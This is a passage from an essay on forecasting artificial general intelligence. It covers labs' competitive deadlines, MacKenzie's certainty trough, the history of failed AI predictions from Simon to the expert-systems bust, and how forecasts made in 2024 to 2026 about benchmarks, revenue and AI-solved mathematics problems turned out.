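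To attract attention and money, researchers make promises about what a technology could do. If sponsors accept a promise, it goes onto official agendas, and managers turn it into targets with dates. Engineers then have to work towards those targets even if they think the promise is unrealistic, and a company that ignores the promise risks falling behind competitors that don't.

Computer chips are the usual example. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. The industry later wrote a slower version of the trend into shared roadmaps, which set out what manufacturers and their suppliers needed to deliver and when. The trend lasted for decades partly because thousands of engineers were working to meet those targets.

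OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and a company that sets such a date can assign staff and computers to meet it. These targets also put pressure on rivals. According to Stanciuc, Coxon argued that researchers inside the labs see the dangers but carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop. He told Mills that there is sometimes "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which helps people justify pushing ahead.

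A lab can therefore act as though AGI were close even if many of its staff doubt it, provided they believe that their rivals believe it. Outsiders who take the labs' enormous spending as proof of conviction may be seeing the effects of fear of the competition. The same pressure may explain a contradiction that critics noticed in November. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the industry to slow down, in the middle of an 11-week period in which METR found that Anthropic had sped up. A company can sincerely want the industry to slow down and still keep going, because stopping alone would only change who leads. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to all the competing labs, opposed it, as did Donald Trump.

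This account makes the word "hype" harder to apply, because a promise that goes well beyond the evidence may still come true by raising the money needed to fulfil it. But money and deadlines can't remove a physical limit, and chip makers' progress slowed as transistors became so small that shrinking them further was difficult and expensive. Van Lente and Rip's account also differs from the theory of deep hype, in which the promise of AGI survives because nobody can check it. People can check a requirement with a date, so if OpenAI has no automated researcher by the end of March 2028, the failure will be public.

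### MacKenzie's certainty trough

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie found a pattern that seems to contradict claims that insiders are confident. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance, he compared how sure different groups were that the missiles were as accurate as their designers said. The people who designed and tested the guidance systems had doubts, because they knew how the accuracy figures were produced and how a test flight differed from a war. Those who relied on the missiles but didn't produce the figures, such as programme managers and officers, were the most certain. People further away, who distrusted the institutions or favoured a rival weapon such as the manned bomber, also had doubts.

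MacKenzie argued that the people who develop a technology are more uncertain about it than its committed users, and that uncertainty rises again among people further from the work. He called the dip among committed users the certainty trough. If it applies to AI, the researchers who train models should be less sure about AGI than the executives, investors and enthusiastic customers one step away.

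O'Donovan and colleagues think their London survey supports this, and conclude that researchers closest to the technology are more uncertain. Researchers in firms did worry about hype more often than those in universities, which is some evidence for their view. But their comparison of companies and universities covers hype, jobs and the environment, not AGI. Most of their respondents worked at universities or research organisations, so few can have been as close to a frontier model as MacKenzie's engineers were to a missile.

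Confident staff at OpenAI and Anthropic seem to be a counterexample, because they make the technology and expect a great deal from it, but their statements are often less certain than the headlines. Hubinger's "more than 10%" leaves most of the probability on human survival, and Coxon wrote that AI "could" kill everyone, not that it would. McCandlish's response to METR was "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much". They are sure that something extreme is possible but unsure whether or when it will happen.

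Anthropic's August report fits MacKenzie's pattern closely. The public version said the speed-up hadn't reached a factor of two, while the version for people who knew the data went back and forth on whether it had. Similarly, in October, Anthropic employees who used the models said they were 12 times as productive, while the METR team and the Anthropic researchers who tried to measure the effect were much more hesitant.

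The employees in those polls include people who build the models. Unlike the missile engineers MacKenzie studied, who didn't use missiles to design new ones, AI researchers spend their days working with coding agents. They are therefore both makers, who know the technology's weaknesses, and devoted users. MacKenzie's certainty trough would predict doubt from the first role and certainty from the second, but it has no rule for combining them.

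A lab could test whether MacKenzie's claim holds for AI by asking staff in different jobs for the dates by which they give AGI a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The claim would hold if the people who train and evaluate models gave a wide range of dates and the sales department gave a narrow one. If the first group gave the narrowest range, either they have evidence that leaves little room for doubt, or selection and company life have overcome the caution that usually comes with detailed knowledge.

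### The same pressures on academics and critics

All of these mechanisms also affect people who doubt that AGI is near. In the invented example, hiring lowered the average among those outside the labs only from 20% to 18%, because the labs took few people. Labs compete much harder for specialists in language models. If such a specialty started with the same mixture of opinions and labs hired 80% of its optimists and 20% of its doubters, the average among the remaining academics would fall to about 13%. A survey of these academics would show deep scepticism about the technology they know best, although none of them had discovered anything wrong with it.

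Universities also have a financial interest in the answer. They can't afford to train frontier models, so professors gain if the next advance depends on new ideas rather than computing power. That may lead an academic to sincerely find the case for new ideas more convincing, just as owning shares may lead an engineer to find the case for scaling more convincing. LeCun has a more direct interest through his company.

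Academics' experience is limited too. They see models only after release, and a reasonable person could have concluded from the public record up to October 2026 that nothing had sped up. But outsiders also see failures that developers may miss, as hospitals did with Epic's sepsis tool. Inside a lab, AI works mainly on software and experiments, and the people who built it are nearby to fix it. Lab engineers may therefore overestimate how well it will do in a hospital, and doctors may make the opposite mistake by assuming that it must be failing everywhere.

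Cascades can also spread doubt about AGI, by the same arithmetic. Few respondents to the AAAI survey are likely to have trained a frontier model, so many of those who doubted that scaling would produce AGI may have relied on the opinions of better-known colleagues. Opinions adopted this way can persist after the evidence has changed. In October 2026 Prospect contrasted AGI with the "real successes" of recent AI, which it said came from models that do one thing very well, such as the protein-folding program AlphaFold2. That was a fair summary some years earlier, but by October 2026 general-purpose language models had already reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

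Critics such as LeCun, who is committed to a rival method, and Bender, who distrusts the companies, resemble the distant doubters in MacKenzie's certainty trough. But MacKenzie's doubters are unsure of the official claims, while some critics are as sure that the claims are false as any executive is that they are true. Certainty in people far from the work needs explaining as much as certainty in insiders does.

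Like Coxon's words, Marcus's praise for GPT-6 Astra and Narayanan and Kapoor's new interest in self-improving AI deserve extra weight, because the three skeptics had reason not to make such concessions. Marcus's audience, for example, was not eager to hear the model praised. Another attack from any of them would count for less.

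## What seventy years of failed forecasts show

Experts began predicting human-level AI in the 1950s, and their early deadlines passed without it. Many sceptics think this record discredits today's forecasts too. In *AI Perception vs. Reality*, a chapter of a 2025 AAAI report, Brooks writes that "All hype bubbles eventually burst", because hype by its nature goes beyond reality. That makes the rule true by definition, so we can't use it to judge whether a particular forecast is hype. We can learn more from the old forecasts by looking at what people predicted, what evidence they had and how wrong they were.

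### Forecasts from 1950 to 1970

In 1950 Alan Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer would imitate a person well enough that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of telling them apart, according to American Heritage. Brooks notes that Turing thought about 128 megabytes of memory would be enough. Many home computers had that much by 2000, but no program could imitate a person that well.

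Herbert Simon and Allen Newell made the best-known forecasts of the period. They had written a program that found proofs of theorems in logic, and in November 1957 Simon told an audience of operations researchers that the world already had machines "that think, that learn, and that create". The speech, which Simon and Newell published in 1958 as *Heuristic Problem Solving*, included four predictions for the next ten years.

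| Prediction for 1967 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s |
| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | Nobody can date this, because Simon and Newell didn't say which critics or how many |
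| Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs or statements about them | This has never happened |

Simon and Newell had little evidence to go on. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes Simon's warning that successful programs of this kind were "still very few". One of his examples had learned to tell the letter A from the letter O. A chess expert quoted in Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* laughed at the prediction "because I knew too much about chess".

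The mathematician Richard Bellman protested against Simon and Newell's forecasts in *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell*, sarcastically offering a rule to anyone who wanted honour as a prophet: "Never make negative predictions." In *Letter to the Editor—Reply*, Simon and Newell (1958) wrote that Bellman considered their forecasts "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist". The forecasts did turn out to be incorrect.

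Simon went on to make broader claims, writing in 1960 that machines would be able to replace people in every role in an organisation in "much less than 25 years". He expected more people to end up pushing wheelbarrows and fewer to work as scientists and executives. In 1965 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Both forecasts had failed by 1985. Contrary to what the theory of deep hype would predict, Simon hadn't kept moving the date back.

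In November 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach wrote in *Life* magazine about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute that could push a ramp up to a platform and roll up it to knock off a block. Darrach quoted Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at MIT, as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky later said that Darrach had misquoted him. Darrach reported that other researchers thought this timetable too hopeful, and many of them said "give us 15 years". Even if Minsky was misquoted, the other researchers' more cautious forecast had failed by 1985.

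### Dreyfus and Lighthill

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked these claims in "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence" (1965), which he wrote for the RAND Corporation, where Simon and Newell had developed their theorem prover. Alchemists' early successes with distillation persuaded them that they could also turn lead into gold, and Dreyfus thought AI researchers were making the same mistake. The researchers' programs worked through lists of possibilities by explicit rules, while people have a vague sense of what matters in a situation and can ignore the rest. He argued that writing more rules would not produce that ability.

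Critics still compare AI to alchemy. Farrell (2026), in *What AI debates have to do with alchemy*, likens the AI industry's hopes of immortality and boundless wealth to those of the alchemists. Dreyfus had compared AI researchers' methods to the alchemists', which made his criticism more useful to the researchers. In the 1970s they put more effort into representing knowledge, partly in response to Dreyfus and other critics, according to slides by the historian Thomas Haigh.

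In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council. Haigh writes in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM) that the council commissioned the review specifically to justify withdrawing money from the country's leading centre for AI, the Edinburgh laboratory of Donald Michie, who had polled computer scientists about AI in 1972. Lighthill approved of industrial automation and computer studies of the brain, but opposed funding attempts to unite them in a general science of machine intelligence.

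One of Lighthill's main objections was the "combinatorial explosion". A program can solve a toy problem by trying every option, but the number of options multiplies with each step. With 30 choices at every step, looking ten steps ahead means checking about 590 trillion sequences. The council wanted a particular answer, so Lighthill should be read warily, but this objection was sound. Researchers soon found that many of AI's central problems belong to a class that no known method can always solve quickly.

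Many histories say that Lighthill's report helped cause the first "AI winter", a collapse in funding and interest from 1974 to 1980, but Haigh argues that this winter never happened. The main American society for AI researchers grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. A few elite laboratories did suffer, because in 1973 Congress barred DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, from funding work without a direct military purpose. People from those laboratories were also the most likely to write memoirs and give speeches, so histories of the field came to reflect their experience.

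### Expert systems and the AI winter

The boom of the 1980s centered on narrower products called expert systems, each of which imitated a specialist in one field. Engineers interviewed the specialist, turned the answers into rules, tested the rules on real cases and corrected the ones that caused mistakes. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a professional's decisions. The computer maker DEC used a system that started with 480 rules to configure customers' orders, and boasted that this system and a related one saved it more than $40 million a year.

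Governments then joined in. Haigh recounts in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM) that Feigenbaum warned Japan would overtake the United States in computing unless Washington invested heavily in expert systems. Feigenbaum had co-founded three companies that stood to benefit. In 1983 DARPA began a Strategic Computing Initiative, which promised the military self-driving vehicles.

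*The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript of a panel at the 1984 AAAI conference on whether the AI boom would collapse. Drew McDermott of Yale, who had criticised the field's research standards in 1976, described a worst case for 1989 in which the self-driving vehicles would fail, every start-up would go under, big companies would lose interest and researchers would rename their projects to get funding. Some people called this an "AI winter", after nuclear winter. McDermott thought this worst case was unlikely. Ron Ohlander of DARPA told the audience that the officials in charge were level-headed and that government funding would probably continue.

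Roger Schank, also of Yale, was more worried. Large companies were setting up AI groups, and many of the people in them had only read a book about AI. When those groups disappointed, he said, the companies' presidents would complain to the government. Schank also admitted to a failed forecast. Ten years earlier a colleague, Eugene Charniak, had told him he was promising too much, and Schank had replied that he could do it in ten years. He now thought he might not manage it in fifty. His forecast was sincere, but he was an expert who had been too optimistic about his own work.

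Most of McDermott's worst case came true. DARPA abandoned its self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987. Companies that had bought expert systems to replace scarce experts had to hire other experts to maintain the rules. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff doing this, and few companies could afford as many. By 2010 English-language books mentioned AI less than a third as often as at the peak, and no AI researcher won a Turing Award between 1995 and 2010. Haigh describes a two-decade slump, though he notes that AI research in South Korea kept growing into the early 1990s.

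According to MIT Technology Review's *Unthinking Machines* (2011), several of AI's founders told a symposium at MIT that the field had made little progress in decades, and Minsky asked why nobody could send robots to repair Japan's damaged nuclear reactors. The next year a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and the present boom began. The experts who had been too optimistic in the 1960s also failed to foresee this change.

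### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 forecasts

Famous mistakes are easy to remember, so a few of them can't show how accurate forecasters are in general. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a database of 257 AI predictions that Singularity Institute researchers had compiled from the literature since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

Armstrong reduced each of these forecasts to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range and the median of a group of experts' answers. When someone had predicted only partial AI or superhuman AI, he used that date unchanged.

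Forecasts of when AI would arrive were often fifty years apart. But of the 62 that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the other 33 (39%). They suggested that predicting AI in about twenty years is appealing because it makes the work sound relevant, and the forecaster will probably have retired before anyone can check. The cluster is modest, though, since any ten-year band would contain 20% of the guesses if they were spread evenly over the next fifty years.

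Armstrong and Sotala also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", which holds that people expect AI to arrive just before they would otherwise die. If the law held, it would support the comparison with religion, because it would suggest that forecasters hope AI will save them. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the expected death. That is strong evidence against the law as they stated it. It doesn't rule out a looser version in which people prefer any date they can expect to see, since a 40-year-old who predicts AI in twenty years can expect to live well past that date.

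Fifteen of the forecasts had already failed, and they had predicted waits much like those of the rest. Armstrong and Sotala thought newer forecasts probably had the same errors. But a forecast could fail by 2012 only if its date had passed, so the failures were bound to include few long waits. A 1975 forecast that AI would take fifty years, for example, could not have been among the fifteen.

Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts and non-experts gave almost identical answers, was a mistake. Grace (2016) pointed out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that their public spreadsheet didn't record who was an expert. They had apparently misread a column that recorded how people reached their forecasts, including by "expert authority". As a result, Brooks, Kurzweil and Moravec each appeared as both an expert and a non-expert. Darrach, the *Life* journalist, counted as an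 expert, while Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, did not. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong redid the count using each forecaster's occupation.

| Group | Expected AI in 10 to 25 years | Expected AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

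Among the groups, people who had chosen to work on AGI expected it soonest, which is consistent with a selection effect. Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. The database also appears to count Michie's poll of 67 people as a single forecast, which would give one person who chose to publish a forecast as much weight as dozens who gave one only when asked.

### Critics who were wrong about machines

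Dreyfus had also mocked the chess programs of his day. In 1967 he lost to Mac Hack, a program written at MIT. The loss did not refute his main argument, since a program can play chess well without any general sense of what matters. But critics who cited particular skills as evidence of what machines lacked often had to pick new ones later.

Some critics avoided this problem by making no testable claim. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that a program could converse perfectly in Chinese without understanding the language. Armstrong and Sotala point out that, on some readings, even an AI that behaved exactly like a human would not count against his argument.

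The critics' most damaging mistake was about neural networks, the technology behind all of today's leading language models. In the late 1950s, Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, an early neural network, with US Navy funding. It multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. It learns by adjusting the weights after mistakes. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert proved that simple perceptrons cannot learn certain tasks, however long they train.

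The simplest example has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and the perceptron should answer "yes" only when exactly one of them is 1. Call the weights a and b and the threshold t. The four cases require that:

- with both inputs 0, the total is 0 and the answer is "no", so t is at least 0;
- with only the first input 1, the answer is "yes", so a is greater than t;
- with only the second input 1, the answer is "yes", so b is greater than t;
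- with both inputs 1, the answer is "no", so a + b is at most t.

If a and b are each greater than t, then a + b is greater than 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so a + b must be greater than t. But the last case requires a + b to be at most t, so no choice of weights works.

A network with an extra layer of units between input and output can do this task easily, but in 1969 nobody had a good way to train one. Minsky and Papert wrote that they expected research on such networks to be "sterile", but they had not proved this. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a method for training networks with many layers that is still in use.

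In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, Olazaran (1996) asked how a proof about simple perceptrons came to be treated as a case against neural networks in general. According to what he calls the official history, Minsky and Papert showed that the approach could not progress and that researchers had to abandon it. Specialists at the time interpreted the results in several ways, but Olazaran argues that this version prevailed because symbolic AI was becoming established, with its own funding and authority. When neural networks revived in the late 1980s, researchers rewrote the official history.

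Haigh's account of the textbooks supports him. Eight people wrote the seven AI textbooks published from 1971 to 1977. All eight had degrees from MIT or Stanford, and Minsky had supervised three of their doctorates. The most widely used of these books never mentioned neural networks. Elaine Rich's successful 1983 textbook mentioned programs that learn from random networks only to report that "none of them have met with any degree of success". A student in the early 1980s could have found complete agreement that neural networks were a dead end, though much of that agreement had been passed down from a few people.

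Papert (1988) mocked the popular version of the story, in which he and Minsky are the villains, by retelling it as a fairy tale about two sister sciences, one natural and one artificial. A commenter on *The Perceptron Controversy*, a LessWrong post, argues that neural networks need so much hardware that nobody could have afforded useful ones twenty years earlier, whatever Minsky and Papert had written. If so, the sceptics of the 1970s were right that neural networks would not work soon, but wrong that they never would.

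Supporters of scaling like this story because experts once wrongly dismissed their method, neural networks. But neural networks now dominate AI funding and textbooks, as symbolic AI did in 1975, so if today's experts are wrongly dismissing an approach, it is probably a different one.

### Which past cases today's forecasts resemble

Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy, asked whether we should adjust our own predictions because of earlier hype. That depends partly on how often such forecasts have failed. Simon and his contemporaries predicted general machine intelligence, but the expert-systems companies mostly sold programs for single jobs. So there has been one major wave of failed AGI forecasts rather than one every decade. Some later forecasts can't be judged yet. Kurzweil expects a computer to pass the Turing test by 2029, and Shane Legg gave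 even odds of AGI by 2028.

A rough calculation shows why the number of false alarms matters. Suppose we start out thinking there is a 50% chance that AI researchers can tell when AGI is near. Suppose also that researchers who can tell would raise a false alarm in one generation out of five, and those who can't would do so in nine out of ten. After one false alarm, the chance that they can tell falls to about 18%, and after two, to about 5%.

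Even if we were certain that researchers couldn't predict when AGI will arrive, it wouldn't follow that AGI is far away. People make premature forecasts about nearly every invention they eagerly await, so we should expect a long record of failed forecasts whether AGI is about to arrive or a century away.

We can learn more from why the old forecasts failed. In *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (Communications of the ACM), Haigh finds that for most of AI's history, programs did impressive things on toy problems and then failed on practical ones. In 1971, Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU answered complicated English questions about coloured blocks on a simulated table. Winograd later said that the demonstration was carefully scripted and that the program was never reliable, even with blocks. Today's language models are far more general, and millions of people use them for unscripted work.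 But agents are less reliable inside companies than METR's measurements suggest. That gap is a milder form of the same problem, and it is the best reason to take the history seriously.

The expert-systems boom is a warning against reading too much into commercial success. Senator's *Implications for AI Research* compares it with the present boom and notes that commercial hopes drive the booms, while the busts also damage research funding. DEC's savings from expert systems were apparently real, but they didn't show that other companies could get similar results. Likewise, revenue from coding assistants is good evidence that they help programmers, but much weaker evidence that they will soon help everyone else.

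Today's forecasters do have two advantages over Simon. One is quicker feedback, which is among the most important of the conditions Armstrong and Sotala list for good expert judgment. Simon waited ten years to learn that he was wrong. People who extrapolate METR's time horizons learn every few months whether new models are on the trend, although they get no feedback on whether the trend leads to AGI. The other advantage is that they have years of measurements to extend, whereas Simon had a handful of programs.

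Measurements help forecasters most if AGI requires only more of the same work. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", which people can predict fairly well, from insight, which they can't. They give the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem from 1859, because nobody could predict when it would be solved. Anyone who thinks AGI needs a new idea should therefore accept that it could arrive earlier or later than they expect.

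Old forecasts are also hard to score. Muehlhauser (2019) found in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that long-range forecasts are often too vague to judge. Simon and Newell's chess forecast is a rare exception. They expected a computer to become chess champion in ten years, and it took forty. If someone who now expects AGI in three years is wrong by the same factor of four, it will arrive in 2038. That is 12 years before the median date that LEAP's experts gave in spring 2026, assuming AGI comes this century.

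## How the forecasts of 2024 to 2026 have fared

Nobody can yet judge forecasts of AGI, but since 2024 people have made many smaller predictions with specific numbers and dates, such as a model's score on a test or a lab's revenue. Many of those dates have passed. Most forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on tests of ability, while the boldest overestimated what it would do in offices, hospitals and cars.

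### Scores, task lengths and revenue

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd compared 18 months of progress with the forecasts of superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself. He found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts did better but still expected it to be slower than it was. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and not by much, since what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. The table combines his main examples with some bolder forecasts.

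| Question | Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 421 survey respondents, around the end of 2024 | 40% | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd, 2025 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | Todd, 2025 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | LEAP experts, superforecasters and public, spring 2026 | 3.4, 3.5 and 3 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |
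| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion a year | $100 billion a year by July 2026 |
| Revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | *AI 2027*, April 2025 | $38 billion a year | About $65 billion a year |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| AI writes 90% of code | Dario Amodei, March 2025 | By September 2025 | Missed |
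| AI is smarter than any single human | Elon Musk, late 2024 | By the end of 2025 | Missed |
| AI outperforms radiologists | Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | By about 2021 | Missed |

The annualised revenue figures are recent sales scaled up to a full year. LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of hard programming contest problems.

Todd's figure of 40% for FrontierMath in 2025 is about right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the best score at the end of that year as 40.7%. But the same article shows that "almost everyone" is too sweeping. It scores a survey that Dean and Lifland ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 (*AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). The median respondent was almost exactly right about FrontierMath and about a test of AI research engineering. They were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer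 use, they forecast 60% and the result was 72.6%. According to AI Futures Project, they also underestimated revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI.

Todd forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026, which was lower than these respondents had expected for the end of 2025. He says he was more optimistic than most of the LEAP panel. People who volunteer to predict benchmark scores probably follow AI closely and expect a lot from it, and in this case that made them more accurate. They were also lucky that OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. That raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, so late respondents had less to guess.

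The LEAP forecasts of time horizons went out of date almost immediately. When the spring 2026 survey opened on 20 April, the longest task that any model could complete 80% of the time was one that takes a person 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, though Todd dates the result to April. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours by December, which implied that the recent speed-up would not last and that horizons would double about every seven months, close to the average pace of 2019 to 2025. Doubling every four months, the rate Daniel Kokotajlo had estimated that spring, would have given a little over six hours by December.

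Todd made the same bet in early 2025, when he often set his forecasts halfway between the older, slower trend and the faster one that began in 2024. He also blames the mistake of expecting scores to grow linearly. Suppose a model scores 2% on a hard test and its score doubles every six months. After six months it scores 4%, and someone who expects it to keep gaining two points every six months would predict 12% after two and a half years. If the doubling continues, the score will be 64%.

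Forecasters had made similar errors before. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores 38 questions from a 2022 tournament and finds that participants, especially superforecasters, underestimated how well language models would do on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Superforecasters are good at predicting politics partly because they assume that things usually change slowly. That assumption has made them less accurate on AI benchmarks, where scores have changed quickly.

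### How far to trust the scoring

Todd has a stake in the result. He co-founded a careers organisation that encourages people to work on AI risk, he sits on the LEAP panel he is scoring, and readers had accused his March 2025 article on AGI of repeating company hype. But he reports his own failures, including two forecasts that fell outside the range he had given, and others can check most of his numbers.

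A less obvious problem is that Todd scored forecasts for the end of 2026 in October of that year. By then, events could already have shown that a forecast was too low, as they did with the 3.4-hour time horizon, but a forecast that was too high cannot fail until 31 December. Scoring before the deadline therefore finds more forecasts that were too low than too high, whatever the true balance. Todd acknowledges that his own forecast of $225 billion in annualised revenue for frontier companies by the end of the year may yet prove too high.

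The forecasts are not independent. A model that improves at reasoning will usually do better at mathematics, programming contests and METR's tasks, and its owner will earn more. A forecaster who misjudged the general speed of progress would miss all of them, so five misses are not five separate pieces of evidence.

People who write forecasting questions need outcomes that anyone can verify, so they favour tests with checkable answers, where AI improves fastest. Cautious forecasters would probably have looked better if the questions had been about household robots or running a school.

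The revenue figures are harder to dismiss, because customers have no stake in whether the forecasts come true. Use at work also grew faster than expected. Most forecasters thought AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and Todd gives the actual figure as 5.7%. But he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

### The mathematics forecasts

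Armstrong and Sotala had used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of an event whose date nobody could predict. In December 2024, researchers answering the AI Impacts survey estimated the date of a similar event, AI solving a long-standing open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. According to Todd, the median answer was about 2054.

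AI did it 21 months later. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* describes the approach. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In July a mathematician at Anthropic announced that Claude Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, about which polynomial maps can be reversed. Soon after, OpenAI announced that an early version of Astra had solved ten major open problems.

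On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026) reports that thousands of agents worked in parallel for 88 hours. In November, an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis. AI had helped solve two Millennium problems within three months, after people had solved one between 2000 and that summer.

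The researchers had expected a wait of about 30 years, roughly 17 times the actual wait. Simon and Newell's forecast about theorems had been wrong in the other direction, by a factor of about four. The 2054 date was also odd because the same survey gave 2042 as the date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents seem unlikely to have pictured both events together, although the two answers do not strictly conflict, since a machine could outdo every mathematician without solving a problem that has defeated them all.

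Other groups came closer, though none expected the result so soon. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. That is equivalent to a constant chance of about 6% a year over 15 years. Panellists who gave higher chances often cited a remark by Demis Hassabis in January 2025 that Google DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems. Those who gave lower chances tended to ignore the remark or dismiss it as company talk. Hassabis's remark proved a better guide than their doubts, although a rival company reached the result first.

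On the forecasting site Metaculus, the 17 people who had answered *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) still had a median date of December 2035 in June 2026. Their question is stricter than LEAP's, because the AI must work independently and a peer-reviewed journal must publish the proof. The independence requirement matters in the Navier–Stokes case. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge had released AI-assisted work on related equations. Buckmaster accused OpenAI of copying their unusual approach, and OpenAI denied having had access to their work. If he is right, the result owes more to human insight than the announcement suggested, though it would count under LEAP's wording either way.

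The most accurate forecast came from the computer scientist Christian Szegedy. In 2020 he noted that computers had beaten people at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, and concluded that they should beat people at proving theorems by 2030. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) recalls that mathematicians took this as a joke because he was extrapolating from two points, and calls his estimate conservative. This is weak support for such extrapolation, since a forecast can be right for poor reasons, but the mathematicians who laughed had no better method.

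Todd had given only a 7% chance of such a result by December 2027. He had expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having new ideas. Many sceptics relied on the same gap, and in 2025 they could still say that language models had produced no important theoretical insight. In mathematics, at least, the gap turned out to be narrow. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) suggests that experts misjudged it because people understand too little about how these systems work to have good mental models of what the next ones will do. The essay also dismisses some mathematicians' hope that the labs will soon lose interest in mathematics as "wishful thinking".

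How much this success reveals about AGI depends on whether mathematics is mainly about solving problems. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, a top honour in mathematics, wrote in September that solving problems is only a "tool and proxy" for understanding. An AI that produces proofs meets the forecasters' test, but mathematicians also decide which questions are worth asking and explain the answers to others. Jacob Tsimerman, who won the medal in July 2026 and then joined OpenAI's safety team, thinks AI will soon do all of that too. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes him as expecting AI to be better than mathematicians at mathematics within two years, which means by mid-2028. Many of the 20 or so mathematicians whom Understanding AI interviewed expected AI to keep complementing them, at least for now.

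Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check a proof. The Navier–Stokes effort used as many as 10,000 agents and computing worth many millions of dollars, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). A lab can tolerate thousands of failed attempts if it can recognise the one that succeeds. A doctor or a judge usually cannot work that way, so the mathematical results are much weaker evidence of when AI will match people in those jobs.

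### Forecasts that were too bold

Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Both periods have passed, and hospitals still employ and train radiologists. Hinton has since said that he meant only the reading of images and was wrong about the timing. AI programs can match specialists on particular kinds of scan, but they don't do the rest of the job, which includes examining patients, advising other doctors and taking responsibility for a diagnosis.

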